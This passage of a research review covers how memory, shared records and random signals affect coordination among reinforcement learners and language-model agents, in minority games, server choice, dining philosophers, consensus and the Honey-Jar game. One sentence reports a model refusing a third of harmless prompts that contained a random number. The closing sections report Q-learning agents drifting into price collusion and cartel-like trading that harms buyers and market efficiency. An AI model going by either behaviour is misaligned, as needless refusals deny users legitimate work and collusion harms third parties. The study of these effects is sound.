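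The overall figure of 43% depends heavily on which scenarios the audit included. Memory helped in all 15 MPE and SMAX scenarios but in only one of the other 22. In the first version of Overcooked, agents can see everything relevant, so memory could add little. Hanabi, by contrast, requires players to reason about hidden cards, and Tessera and colleagues attribute its result to the algorithms' failure to use memory well. The audit therefore measures what two common algorithms gained from history, and better algorithms might gain more.

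Simple Spread, one of the MPE tasks, is close to a pure splitting task because agents must cover different landmarks without sending messages. Memory significantly improved their results, and their actions depended more on history than in the other two MPE tasks. So history can help learning agents split up, at least when they can observe each other's movements and use a network that does not need a separate table row for every possible past. The audit compared agents with and without memory, but did not test how performance changes as the history gets longer.

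### Varying only the history

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied how many past rounds of everyone's decisions the agents could see, from 0 to 80, while keeping the agents and games the same. Seven language models each played four social dilemmas against copies of themselves for up to 500 rounds. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as the visible history grew. In the other ten, it stayed at 95% or higher.

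Agents usually needed some history to cooperate. In a game in which players must trust each other to share gains, for example, the model Gemma-3-12B cooperated 1.4% of the time with no history, 51.2% with two rounds and 9.5% with 80. Liu and colleagues then kept the record at 80 rounds but replaced all except the latest two with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, so the main problem was the many past defections in the record rather than its length.

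This failure differs from a Q-learner's shortage of experience because the language models did not update their parameters during play and so had no table of values to fill. Asking them to reason step by step often made the decline worse, but training one small model on examples of forward-looking reasoning largely removed it. The models were open and mostly small by current standards, and stronger models may react differently. The games were social dilemmas, so the experiment does not show how record length affects agents that need to split up.

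A decisive experiment for independent learners would use one type of Q-learner in one minority game and vary only the history. It could compare five kinds of history, each at lengths such as 1, 2, 5 and 10 rounds.

| What each agent sees | States for m rounds |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1 |
| Its own choices | 2^m |
| Its own choices and results | 4^m |
| The winning sides | 2^m |
| Invented winning sides, the same for everyone | 2^m |

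Comparing the second and third rows would test whether the bursts found by Zhang and colleagues come from missing information. An agent in the third row can work out every recent winner, so if it did worse than an agent in the fourth row, the likely cause would be its larger table. Comparing the true record with the invented one, which has as many states, would extend Cavagna's test from agents with fixed tables to agents that can rewrite theirs.

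The experimenter would need to tune the temperature and learning rate separately for each kind of record, since settings that suit two states may not suit 1,024. The games should also run much longer than 10,000 rounds. A million rounds would give a learner with 1,024 states about 490 updates per action instead of five. If learners with long records then did as well as those with short ones, the early gap would have come from a lack of experience. If they did not, the experimenter could stop all but one agent from learning and retrain that one from scratch. If a long record helped it against these fixed opponents but not against opponents that were still learning, that would show that the old entries had become out of date.

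## Whether a shared record sends agents to the same place

Every agent sees the same public record, whatever its length. In the minority game with strategy tables, this made agents crowd onto one side. A third dispute is whether shared information makes agents in general act alike when they need to differ.

Most of the recent evidence comes from language models that read a record in their prompt and then choose an action. Unlike Q-learners, these models do not update their weights as they play, so a model given the same prompt again will choose each answer with the same probability as before, even if the earlier results were bad. These experiments can therefore show how agents respond to a shared record, but not whether learners would eventually learn to avoid a bad response.

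### Two servers and a success record

In a November 2026 study, Ezaki and colleagues gave each of 16 agents one job and four rounds to complete it. In every round, an agent sends its job to server A or server B, or waits. Server B can process two jobs per round. Server A can process none for the first two rounds, then recovers and can process six per round. A server with too many requests picks among them at random, and the agents it turns away can try again while rounds remain. All the agents see the same capacity report, but it is two rounds old, so it still lists A as unavailable after the recovery.

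To isolate the effect of sharing, Ezaki and colleagues scripted the first three rounds. Every agent went to B in the first two, and B completed four jobs. In the third, one agent went to A and 11 went to B, and the servers completed three more jobs. Nine agents then had one round left, in which the servers could complete at most eight jobs. In one version, the agents' prompts did not mention the success at A, while in the other they included a record that A had served a request in the previous round. In the main comparison, the agents had also read that A might recover once and would then stay up, so the record proved that A was working.

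The table shows the results for two models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, with two layouts of the capacity report. Each figure is an average over 12 groups.

| Model and layout | Chose A, record withheld | Chose A, record shared | Jobs done, record withheld | Jobs done, record shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Luna, compact | 8% | 74% | 2.75 | 7.33 |
| Luna, expanded | 27% | 98% | 4.33 | 6.17 |
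| Haiku, compact | 24% | 100% | 4.17 | 6.00 |
| Haiku, expanded | 26% | 100% | 4.33 | 6.00 |

Averaged over the layouts, the record raised the share of agents choosing A by 68.5 percentage points for Luna and 75.0 for Haiku. It also increased the number of completed jobs in every row. But in all 24 Haiku groups that saw the record, all nine agents went to A, which completed six jobs, and none went to B. Any one agent that switched to B would have been certain to complete its job, compared with a 6/9 chance at A.

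### What identical agents could have achieved

The servers could have completed eight jobs if, say, seven agents had gone to A and two to B. Agents with identical prompts cannot arrange such a split. A fairer comparison is the symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which every agent chooses A with the same probability p and has the same chance of success at either server.

Suppose k of the other eight agents choose A. An agent that also chooses A is one of k + 1 there, so it succeeds for certain if k is at most 5 and with probability 6/(k + 1) otherwise. An agent that chooses B is one of 9 − k there, so it succeeds for certain if k is 7 or 8 and with probability 2/(9 − k) otherwise. The average chances of success at A and B are equal when p is 0.811, as the table shows.

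| Others who choose A | Probability | Success at A | Success at B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0.187 | 6/9 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.349 | 6/8 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.285 | 6/7 | 2/3 |
| 5 | 0.133 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 4 or fewer | 0.047 | 1 | 2/5 or less |
| Average | | 0.810 | 0.810 |

Nine agents that each succeed with probability 0.810 complete 7.29 jobs on average, compared with six when they all choose A. Independent agents could average slightly more, 7.40 jobs, if each chose A with probability 0.741. In equilibrium, too many agents choose A because each considers only its own chance of success.

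With the compact report, Luna chose A 74% of the time, almost exactly the best probability. A shared record therefore does not have to cause crowding, even among identical agents. But Luna probably did not calculate the best probability, because it chose A 98% of the time when the same facts were in the expanded layout.

The benchmark assumes that agents know how many of them are left, but the prompts did not include this number. Adding it made little difference. Haiku still chose A every time. Luna's share of A choices rose from 71% to 92% with the compact report and fell from 100% to 80% with the expanded one.

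### Alike without copying

The nine agents chose at the same time without seeing each other's choices, so they could not copy one another. They had identical prompts, which made their choices nine draws from the same distribution. To check this explanation, Ezaki and colleagues estimated each condition's choice probabilities from 11 groups and used those probabilities to predict how many jobs the twelfth would complete. In the 34 conditions where choices varied, the average prediction differed from the average result by only 0.056 jobs.

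More reasoning did not help. In a later test of five models with the expanded report, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 reasoned at medium effort before answering. They completed 6.00 jobs on average after seeing the record, much like Haiku (6.00) and Luna (6.04). Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did worse, at 4.88. Nearly all of its groups used both servers, but its agents sent too many requests (147 of 216) to B, the smaller server.

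This test also showed that the benefit of sharing is unstable. Luna and Haiku now sent about half their requests to A even without the record, so sharing it changed their completed jobs by only −0.25 and +0.25. Sol, which had almost ignored A without the record, went from 2.12 completed jobs to 6.00 with it.

In a simpler experiment, the shared information was closer to the public totals of the minority game. Server A could process six jobs per round and server B two, and neither broke down. When Luna's agents saw how many requests each server had received and completed in the last round, all 12 groups followed the same pattern. All 16 agents went to A, the ten that A rejected switched to B, and the eight that B rejected went back to A. The average job finished 1.25 rounds after the start. When agents saw only their own results and the number of jobs still waiting, most rejected agents tried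 A again, and the average fell to 0.83 rounds, compared with 0.5 for a perfect split. The agents that saw the totals were trying to avoid the crowded server, but they crowded the other one because they all switched at once.

The same totals helped when A had broken down, because they could show a success there before the capacity report reflected A's recovery. When Haiku's agents were not told how A might recover, they missed 74.0% of deadlines without the totals and 19.8% with them. Removing the totals to prevent crowding would therefore also remove the agents' earliest sign that A had recovered.

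### When crowding costs nothing

Agents that all choose A do not always waste capacity. Suppose n jobs remain, there are h rounds left, and the servers can process a and b jobs per round. Sending everything to A then loses

min{n, h(a + b)} − min{n, ha}

jobs that the two servers could have completed together. In the main experiment this is 8 − 6 = 2. With a second round left, A alone can process 12 jobs, so all nine get done and nothing is lost. The loss is also zero if only six jobs remain. Haiku's agents chose A every time in all of these cases, and their losses matched the formula exactly.

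Crowding can also outweigh the benefit of the shared information. When Ezaki and colleagues reduced A's capacity to three, the success record raised Luna's share of requests to A from 36% to 91%, so the small server attracted nearly as many agents as a large one. As a result, completed jobs fell from 4.71 to 3.75.

### Small groups and coin flips

Two other studies from 2026 compare agents that see past demand with agents that flip coins. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had three or four language models play a version of the El Farol game for 30 to 100 rounds. The agents knew the capacity and the group size, and usually saw attendance for the last five to ten rounds along with their own results.

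With four agents and two places at the bar, the bar is overloaded when three or four agents go. If each goes with probability 1/2, this happens in 5 of the 16 equally likely outcomes, or 31.25% of rounds. Groups of smaller models, such as GPT-3.5, overloaded the bar in 53.8% of rounds, and groups of larger models, such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did so in 72.5%.

Mori and Johnson attribute this to agents reasoning similarly about a shared history, which would correlate the agents' choices and make attendance vary more. For four agents, a correlation of 0.5 between any two makes the variance of attendance 2.5 times what it would be if they chose independently.

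The larger models went too often, so correlation between their choices cannot be the whole explanation for the overload. If average attendance had equalled the capacity of two, overload could have occurred in at most two thirds of rounds, with three agents going in those rounds and none in the others. Overload occurred in 72.5% of rounds, so average attendance must have been at least 2.175.

Groups of three agents with one place show this even more clearly. Mori and Johnson gave each agent a personality, and all-optimist groups overloaded the bar in 89% of rounds. Three independent agents that each went 80% of the time would overload it in 89.6% of rounds, and Mori and Johnson's measure of diversity implies a typical correlation of only about 0.06 between two optimists' choices. The optimists kept going even though the record showed the bar was nearly always too full, so they were closer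 to ignoring the record than to all reacting to it. Groups of cautious agents overloaded the bar in 25.0% of rounds, about the same as if each agent had flipped a coin weighted to match the capacity.

Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the comparison between larger and smaller models is also uncertain, because personalities and exploration methods varied between runs too. All the language models saw past attendance, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the record from that of the models.

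*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) used seven agents built on much smaller models, from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families. Each model receives the last ten demand figures as a string of digits and predicts the next one. Code outside the model adds up the probabilities of all figures within the capacity, and the agent uses the total to decide how likely it is to go. An adjustable number sets how strongly the agent follows or opposes its model's forecast. In some versions this number changes during play, so these agents adapt a little even though their models do not.

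Johnson compared agents at five levels of sophistication. Each agent at the lowest level flips a coin weighted so that average demand equals capacity. The higher levels add adaptation, different models, or both, and the highest also lets agents form groups with others of similar disposition. When capacity was below about half the number of agents, the coin flippers had the fewest overloads. Above that point, the most sophisticated agents had the fewest, with almost none when capacity was plentiful. The crossover stayed near half the number of agents in groups of 7, 11 and 15.

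The ratio may reflect the agents' intelligence less than it appears to. Johnson reports that when capacity is plentiful, demand from the most sophisticated agents stays around three or four instead of rising to fill it. Seven agents flipping fair coins would produce similar demand, averaging 3.5. The table shows how often they would overload the resource with fair coins and with coins weighted to match the capacity.

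| Capacity | Capacity per agent | Weighted coins | Fair coins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.29 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.57 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.71 | 36% | 6% |

Fair coins do worse than weighted ones below a ratio of 0.5 and better above it, the same crossover Johnson found. Agents can therefore produce this pattern without any skill, by keeping demand near half the group. At high capacity their overload is low, but they also leave places unused.

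Johnson's comparison of different kinds of group is more relevant to the shared record. When capacity was scarce, identical models that adapted did worst, because all seven agents could end up moving together. Using different models reduced overload, and letting agents form groups reduced it by about another 12 percentage points at a capacity of two, because they usually split into two opposed groups of three and one lone agent. If a group that moves together contributes up to its size squared to the variance of demand, this split limits the total to 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, compared with 49 for a single group of seven.

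### Memory and deadlock

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested the effect of memory directly using the dining philosophers problem, in which agents must avoid all doing the same thing. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each agent needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up their left fork at once, nobody can eat, a state called deadlock.

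Agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash with no memory deadlocked in 90% of 30 episodes. Agents that could see their own observations and actions from the last three steps deadlocked in 85% of 20 episodes, and agents that could see the last five steps deadlocked in 90% of 20 episodes. Agents that chose random actions deadlocked in only 13% of episodes.

These samples are too small to rule out a moderate benefit. The 95% interval for three steps of memory runs from 64% to 95%. With samples of 30 and 20 episodes, the experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 55%, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller fall. Hasan and BusiReddyGari say only that their experiment does not show that memory helps. The experiment is even weaker evidence about harm, because a rate that starts at 90% has little room to rise.

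Memory may also have come too late to matter, because if all the agents take their left forks in the first step, the episode counts as a deadlock before they have any history to remember. Each agent remembered only what it had seen itself, so the test concerns private history rather than a shared record.

Information about the present had a much larger effect. When Gemini's agents took turns within each step, so that each saw the forks its neighbours had already taken, none of 30 episodes ended in deadlock. But Claude Opus 4.5 deadlocked in 60% of episodes when its agents took turns, largely because they waited too often.

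### Agreement among 1,000 agents

Responding alike helps agents in a matching task. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) gave agents two options and no reason to prefer either. Each agent started with a random choice. The experimenters then picked one agent at a time, showed it every other agent's current choice and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to agree, according to *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), which covered the work when *Science Advances* published it in August 2026.

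In groups of 50, agents running GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus all agreed in every one of 20 runs, while those running GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did. For nearly all the models, the probability of choosing the first option followed the same formula:

P = ½ · [1 + tanh(βm)],

where m is the first option's share minus the second's. De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force. Suppose 60% of the group favours the first option, so m is 0.2. An agent with β = 0.5 chooses it 55% of the time, and one with β = 3.75, the value that fits GPT-4 Turbo's agreement times, chooses it 82% of the time.

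A group stays divided when β is below 1. Above 1, a majority forms, but it may never include everyone. When nearly all the agents agree, each one has a probability of about 1/(1 + e^(2β)) of dissenting on its turn. If β is 2, a group of 50 has about 0.9 dissenters on average and will often be unanimous, but a group of 1,000 has about 18. Unanimity becomes likely when the average number of dissenters is below one, which requires β to exceed roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or 3.45 for 1,000 agents.

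For most models, β also shrinks as the group grows. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that agreement becomes impractical above about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they examined. The agreement time for GPT-4 Turbo at 1,000 agents comes from a single run. These models are now old, so the limits are weak evidence about newer ones.

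The server experiment differs from De Marzo's in more than the task. De Marzo's agents moved one at a time and saw current choices, while the agents with jobs moved at the same time and saw only the past. The same model may also follow a majority in one task and avoid it in another. For example, Luna's rejected agents all left the crowded server. In both experiments, agents with the same information tended to respond in the same way, which produced agreement in De Marzo's experiment and idle capacity on the servers.

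### Shared and private memory in teams

Teams of language models often keep a memory of past tasks, and each agent adds relevant entries to its prompt. In *Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Systems via Decentralized Memory*, Hao, Long and Zhao (2026) argue that sharing one memory makes the agents alike and removes the variety that a team is meant to provide.

DecentMem gives each agent a private memory with two parts. One stores the agent's past solutions, and the other holds new ideas that the model generates for the current task. The agent picks the first part with probability w/(w + 1), so if w is 3, it reuses past experience 75% of the time. When reuse improves the solution, w rises by 0.5. When it doesn't, w is halved, but never falls below 1. The agent adjusts its balance between exploitation and exploration this way, without changing the model's weights.

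On tests of mathematics, coding, question answering and simulated physical tasks, DecentMem beat the strongest shared memory by 8.6% on average and up to 23.8%. It beat teams without memory by up to 52.5%. The advantage over shared memory was largest in a framework where agents choose their own partners and smallest in one where a designer fixes the workflow. But the shared memories lacked DecentMem's supply of new ideas and its adjustable balance, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from privacy.

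*CoMem* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) combines private and shared memory. Each agent keeps its own lessons, and a lesson moves to a common store only after agents have used it a minimum number of times with above-average results. The paper compares this design with no memory and six earlier memory designs in four frameworks for running teams of agents. On PDDL, a set of planning problems, the earlier designs did worse than no memory in 19 of 24 comparisons, in one case by 20 percentage points. CoMem did better than no memory in all four frameworks, by 1.7 to 9.4 points.

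Yu and colleagues give two reasons for the failures: unreliable lessons pile up in a common store, and agents lose their specialised roles as they absorb each other's experience. Only the second is about agents becoming alike, and success rates cannot show which reason is responsible. CoMem succeeds even though its agents still share a common store, which suggests that filtering matters. These teams also do not compete for limited places. When their agents become alike, they lose variety of ideas rather than leaving a server idle, so the results support private records in splitting tasks only by analogy.

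### Making the agents differ

If agents crowd because their prompts are identical, giving them different prompts should help. Ezaki and colleagues tested this by adding a number between 0 and 1 to each agent's prompt, with no instruction on how to use it. In one version, all nine agents in a group got the same number, and in the other, each got a different one. Both versions used the same 24 numbers equally often, so they differed only in how the prompts were grouped. The table shows the average number of jobs completed in the final round, out of a possible eight.

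| Number in the prompt | Sol | Gemini | Haiku |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.00 | 5.04 | 6.00 |
| Same for the whole group | 5.12 | 5.50 | 6.00 |
| Different for each agent | 7.25 | 7.25 | 6.00 |

Sol and Gemini chose A about equally often in the last two rows, so the gain came from agents in the same group making different choices. In a related test, Sol never chose B when its number was below 0.7 and chose it two thirds of the time when the number was higher. With a common number, most of a group could therefore choose B together, which is why a common number was worse for Sol than no number.

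A common random signal helped Cavagna's agents, but those agents held different strategy tables and so could respond to it differently. Copies of one model don't have different tables, so a common signal moves them in the same direction.

How well the remedy works also depends on the model. The numbers had no effect on Haiku and little effect on Luna. In the five-model test, Opus refused to answer a third of the prompts that contained a number.

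Explicit rules worked better, as long as they covered every agent. When Ezaki and colleagues told agents with numbers below 0.22 to choose B and let the others choose freely, Haiku's completed jobs rose from 6.00 to 7.33, but Luna's fell from 6.25 to 5.25. More than half of Luna's free agents also chose B, perhaps because they expected the others to choose A. When the rule also told the remaining agents to choose A, Sol and Haiku followed it exactly and completed 7.46 jobs.

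Even this rule leaves the number of agents at each server to chance. The group completes all eight jobs only if two or three of the nine agents draw a number below 0.22, which happens about 51% of the time. If two particular agents were assigned to B, the group would complete all eight every time, but whoever assigned them would have to know which agents still had jobs and what each server could handle.

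Agents at the philosophers' table can take fixed roles because each has a numbered seat. Hasan and BusiReddyGari told even-numbered agents to take their right fork first and odd-numbered agents their left. None of 20 episodes ended in deadlock, and the group ate 0.73 meals per step. Telling agents to wait a turn or two at random also eliminated deadlock, but the group ate only 0.28 meals per step because waiting agents leave forks unused. Of all the methods tested on five agents, fixed roles produced the most meals but divided them least equally.

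## What counts as efficient coordination

Whether the philosophers with fixed roles coordinated well depends on the measure. Researchers variously assess how much of a resource agents use, how equally they share it, how regularly they take turns, and how much reward they receive.

Suppose two agents, A and B, share a resource that can serve one of them per round. The table compares four ways of sharing eight rounds. Equality is the smaller number of wins divided by the larger. The longest wait is the most rounds in a row that either agent goes without winning. CALT is a turn-taking score, defined below. In the last column, a win earns 3 for A and 1 for B.

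| Winners | Rounds used | Equality | CALT | Longest wait | Joint earnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ABABABAB | 8 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 16 |
| ABBAABBA | 8 | 1 | 0.68 | 2 | 16 |
| AAAABBBB | 8 | 1 | 0.36 | 4 | 16 |
| AAAAAAAA | 8 | 0 | 0.25 | 8 | 24 |

All four sequences use the resource fully. Neither total use nor volatility shows who wins. The equality measure separates only the last sequence from the others, while CALT ranks all four. The last sequence has the highest joint earnings because A gains more from each win.

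### The Honey-Jar Game

*Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) tested whether independent Q-learners come to take turns in a game about bear cubs that share one jar of honey and cannot communicate. *The Coordination Gap*, by the same team, describes the game more fully.

Every agent starts each episode two steps from the jar. In each round, all agents choose at the same time whether to move one step or stay, and they can see each other's positions. The episode ends when at least one agent reaches the jar. An agent that arrives alone gets 100. If several of the n agents arrive together, but not all, each of those arriving gets 100/n. If all n arrive together, they get nothing. An agent that holds back also gets nothing if anyone else arrives, so it has little reason to give way unless the others will later give way to it.

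Each agent keeps its own Q-table, with a learning rate of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.999. It explores by the epsilon-greedy rule, with ε falling from 0.9 to 0.004 over the first three quarters of training. Training lasts 1,000 episodes for two agents, 4,721 for three, 31,839 for five, 174,583 for eight and 385,281 for ten. Agents see the current positions and, in one of the two versions, also which agent, if any, won the last episode alone.

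The ideal is perfect alternation, in which each agent wins alone exactly once in every n consecutive episodes. CALT measures how close a group comes to it. For every run of n consecutive episodes, it is

(f/t)² · Σ(n − y) / (n(n − 1)),

where f is the number of different agents that reached the jar, t is the total number of arrivals, and y is the number of arrivals in each episode. The first factor falls when the same agents keep arriving, and the second falls when agents collide. The final score is the average over all such runs.

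Suppose three agents play six episodes, won by A, B, C, then A and B together, then C, then A. The first three episodes have three arrivals by three different agents and no ties, so they score 1. The other three runs of three consecutive episodes each contain the tie and have four arrivals by three agents, so each scores (3/4)² × 5/6 ≈ 0.47. CALT is the average of the four scores, 0.60.

### Equal shares of a poor result

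The table shows results for three agents that see only positions. Efficiency is the group's total reward as a share of what it would get if one agent arrived alone in every episode.

| Measure | Q-learners | Random play |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Efficiency | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| CALT | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Reward fairness | 0.92 | 0.97 |

The Q-learners shared their rewards almost equally but wasted nearly half of what was available. Agents that moved at random wasted much less, because their random delays often made them arrive at different times. Exactly one of three random agents arrives first in 68% of episodes, according to the formula in *The Coordination Gap*.

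Reward fairness is a particularly weak guide here. *The Coordination Gap* defines it as the lowest total reward divided by the highest, leaving out agents that earned nothing. By that rule AAAAAAAA is perfectly fair, because only A counts. Papadopoulos and colleagues instead divide the average reward by the highest, which gives the same sequence a fairness of 0.5. Two agents can't score below 0.5 under this formula, but they report 0.49 for two Q-learners, so they probably calculated their figures with the first formula.

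Collisions seem to contribute more to the low turn-taking scores than a few agents dominating access to the jar, which is the cause *The Coordination Gap* gives. Another of the paper's measures, EALT, is calculated over each run of n episodes, where n is the number of agents. It multiplies the number of episodes with a sole winner by the number of different agents that reached the jar, then divides by n². If one agent won every episode alone, efficiency would be 100% and EALT would be 1/n, or 0.33 for three agents. The three Q-learners scored 0.20, below the score for one agent winning every time.

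Papadopoulos and colleagues also propose a faster measure, based on how often each agent wins alone and how long it waits between wins. Across 30 sets of results, it ranked groups in nearly the same order as CALT and EALT, so the low scores do not depend on one formula. They reproduced the score of five Q-learners with a constructed sequence in which three or four agents stop winning for at least 90% of the run and the rest take turns. But that sequence has a sole winner in every episode, so its efficiency would be 100%, and it does not explain why the learners' efficiency was only 46%.

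### A record of the last winner

The memory comparison gives EALT scores for both versions of the game. The deficit is the percentage by which Q-learners fall short of random play.

| Agents | Random play | Without the record | Deficit | With the record | Deficit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.651 | 0.522 | 20% | 0.513 | 21% |
| 3 | 0.545 | 0.200 | 63% | 0.203 | 63% |
| 5 | 0.410 | 0.087 | 79% | 0.099 | 76% |
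| 8 | 0.251 | 0.029 | 88% | 0.109 | 57% |
| 10 | 0.183 | 0.014 | 92% | 0.166 | 10% |

Agents that see only positions cannot take turns perfectly once they stop exploring, although *The Coordination Gap* states that agents could represent perfect turn-taking in either version. Every episode starts from the same positions, so agents with fixed preferences make the same moves and get the same result every time. The best they can do is let one agent always win, for an EALT of 1/n. This is below random play at every group size in the table, for example 0.10 against 0.18 with ten agents. The deficit without the record is therefore weaker evidence about Q-learning than it seems.

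The record lets the agents take turns, with agent 2 going after agent 1 has won, agent 3 after agent 2, and so on. The deficits of 63% for three agents and 76% for five are therefore the better evidence that Q-learners failed to find an available solution.

A simple explanation is that the agents could not learn the value of yielding. An agent that yields benefits only in later episodes. If its updates don't include rewards from beyond the current episode, as is usual in episodic tasks, those later benefits cannot raise its estimate for yielding, however high the discount factor is.

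The apparent recovery at ten agents is probably not turn-taking. Ten agents can be in 1,024 combinations of positions before anyone reaches the jar. The record can show any of ten winners or none, which raises the number of situations to 11,264. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that agents never visit many of these, which makes their behaviour more variable. That could bring them closer to random play, which scores only 0.183 with ten agents. CALT recovers much less. At ten agents with the record it is 0.048, still 57% below the random score of 0.111.

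CALT also rose during early exploration and then fell as agents explored less. The published scores are averages over the whole training run, including many episodes of nearly random play, so the agents' final behaviour may have been worse than the scores suggest.

### One learner, one game and two seeds

The results come from a single set of learning parameters, averaged over two random seeds, so they show little about how much runs vary. *The Coordination Gap* reports one check with a deep Q-network for three agents, which scored 0.126 on CALT, close to the table-based learners' 0.134. The paper describes its results as a documented failure of one kind of learner and leaves open whether better algorithms would beat random play.

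Two agents may have had too little training. Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla (2020), in *Loss Aversion Fosters Coordination Among Independent Reinforcement Learners*, studied a related game in which two agents each choose between a large and a small reward and get nothing if they choose the same one. The agents saw the outcome of the previous episode. When each agent made a single choice per episode, they always learned to take turns if the discount factor was above 0.995, the learning rate was below 0.5 and training lasted more than 100,000 episodes. The Honey-Jar learners met the first two conditions, but two of them trained for only 1,000 episodes.

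The comparison is imperfect because the loser in that game still gets the small reward. Turn-taking disappeared at a high discount factor when agents could change direction while moving towards a reward, as cubs can in the Honey-Jar Game. Lack of training is also a weaker explanation for the results with ten Honey-Jar agents, which had 385,281 episodes.

People needed only about 25 rounds to start taking turns in the related game. Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla sped up their agents' learning by reducing an agent's reward whenever its partner had earned more over the last two episodes. Turn-taking then appeared within 10,000 episodes in both versions. The agents still sent no messages, but each agent's learning now depended on a record of its partner's rewards.

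The efficiency figure also depends on how much reward a collision wastes. Papadopoulos and colleagues reran the Honey-Jar Game with a rule under which agents that arrive together split the full 100. CALT changed by 9.8% with three agents and by only 0.2% with eight, so the pattern of arrivals was nearly the same as under the original rule, where it was very wasteful. Under the new rule, efficiency is 100% whenever anyone reaches the jar, because collisions waste nothing.

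### When buyers pay for coordination

In the Honey-Jar Game, only the agents gain or lose from how well they coordinate, whereas buyers pay more when sellers coordinate on a high price.

*Q-learning with biased policy rules* (Compte, 2023) gives an example with two sellers of similar products. Each product costs 1 to make, and each seller picks one of seven prices from 1.4 to 2.0. If both charge 1.4, neither gains by changing its price alone, so this is the competitive outcome. Their joint profit is highest when both charge 1.9. The table gives the results per 100 potential buyers. The profits are Compte's, rescaled, and the other rows follow from the same demand formula. The buyers' gain is what the products are worth to them minus what they pay.

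| | Both charge 1.4 | Both charge 1.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Profit of each seller | 19.7 | 35.3 |
| People who buy | 99 | 78 |
| Buyers' gain | 71.8 | 25.6 |
| Total for sellers and buyers | 111.2 | 96.2 |

The higher price gives the two sellers a combined 31.2 more but costs buyers 46.2, so the sellers coordinate better in terms of their own gains while the market as a whole becomes less efficient.

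Each seller has a short-term incentive to undercut the other. If one charges 1.6 while the other stays at 1.9, its profit rises from 35.3 to 47.8, a gain of 12.5. But if both then charge 1.4 in the next round, the seller that undercut earns 15.6 less than it would have at the high price. With a discount factor of 0.95, that loss is worth 14.8, which exceeds the gain, so one round of low prices makes undercutting unprofitable.

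A seller can respond in this way only if it knows past prices. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues studied Q-learners that set their prices based on earlier prices, and the agents learned to charge more than the competitive price. With seven possible prices, a record of both sellers' last prices has only 49 possible values, so an agent can keep separate estimates for the case where both charged 1.9 and the case where its rival undercut it. Compte explains that this memory mattered because Calvano's agents gradually stopped exploring. Without exploration, agents that cannot respond to each other's prices do not keep prices high.

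### Learning from one's own past profits

Compte removed the memory but let the agents keep exploring. Each seller then had one estimate per price, which summarised its own past profits and was hidden from the other seller. The sellers explored in 10% of rounds, with a learning rate of 0.1, and started with estimates that favoured the lowest price. Over eight simulations of 100,000 rounds, both charged the lowest price 60% of the time. Their profits averaged about 22.5 each, in the units of the table, which is 14% above the competitive level but far below 35.3. Exploration accounts for part of the increase.

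Neither seller can escape the low price on its own. If one raises its price to 1.9 while the other stays at 1.4, its profit falls from 19.7 to 4.2 and its rival's rises to 37.1. The first seller learns to avoid high prices, while its rival learns to value low prices more. As in the climbing game, both have to change at about the same time.

Luck can help agents cooperate if it affects both at once. Compte tested this in a prisoner's dilemma with random payoffs. When the agents explored in 5% of rounds, both cooperated 48% of the time if their luck was shared, but only 5% of the time if it was independent. A run of bad luck lowers an agent's estimate of the payoff from defecting, and when it affects both agents, they may try cooperating at the same time. When they explored in 25% of rounds, both cooperated 6% of the time in either case. Shared luck thus acted like a common signal, although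 neither agent saw any record of the other.

Owners of such algorithms may also bias them towards cooperation. In a version without luck, Compte added a small bonus for cooperating when agents compared their estimates. Both agents cooperated 16% of the time without the bonus, 50% when one agent had it, and 74% when both did. When only one agent had the bonus, its own average payoff rose from 1.16 to 1.45, so a selfish owner would want to add it. In the pricing game, similar biases led sellers to charge mostly above the competitive price. A regulator might find such a small change hard to detect.

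### Two ways to trade less

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found a similar conflict of interests in a simulated financial market. Two Q-learners act as speculators. In each period they learn the true value of a new asset and choose how much to trade. Their orders move the price towards that value, which reduces their profit. A noise trader places random orders, other investors respond to the price but not to news about the asset, and a market maker sets the price.

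Suppose the asset is worth d more than its average value, and each unit bought raises the price by λ. Two competing speculators each buy d/(3λ). The price rises two thirds of the way to the true value, and each earns d²/(9λ). If they acted as a cartel, each would buy d/(4λ). The price would rise halfway, and each would earn d²/(8λ), or 12.5% more.

Dou and colleagues gave each learner the last price, the last true value and the current true value. With little noise trading and many investors who ignore news, the learners captured about 75% of the possible gain from acting as a cartel. Their profits were about 10% above the competitive level. By the formulas above, the price would move about 58% of the way to the true value instead of 67%, so other traders could learn less from it about what the asset is worth.

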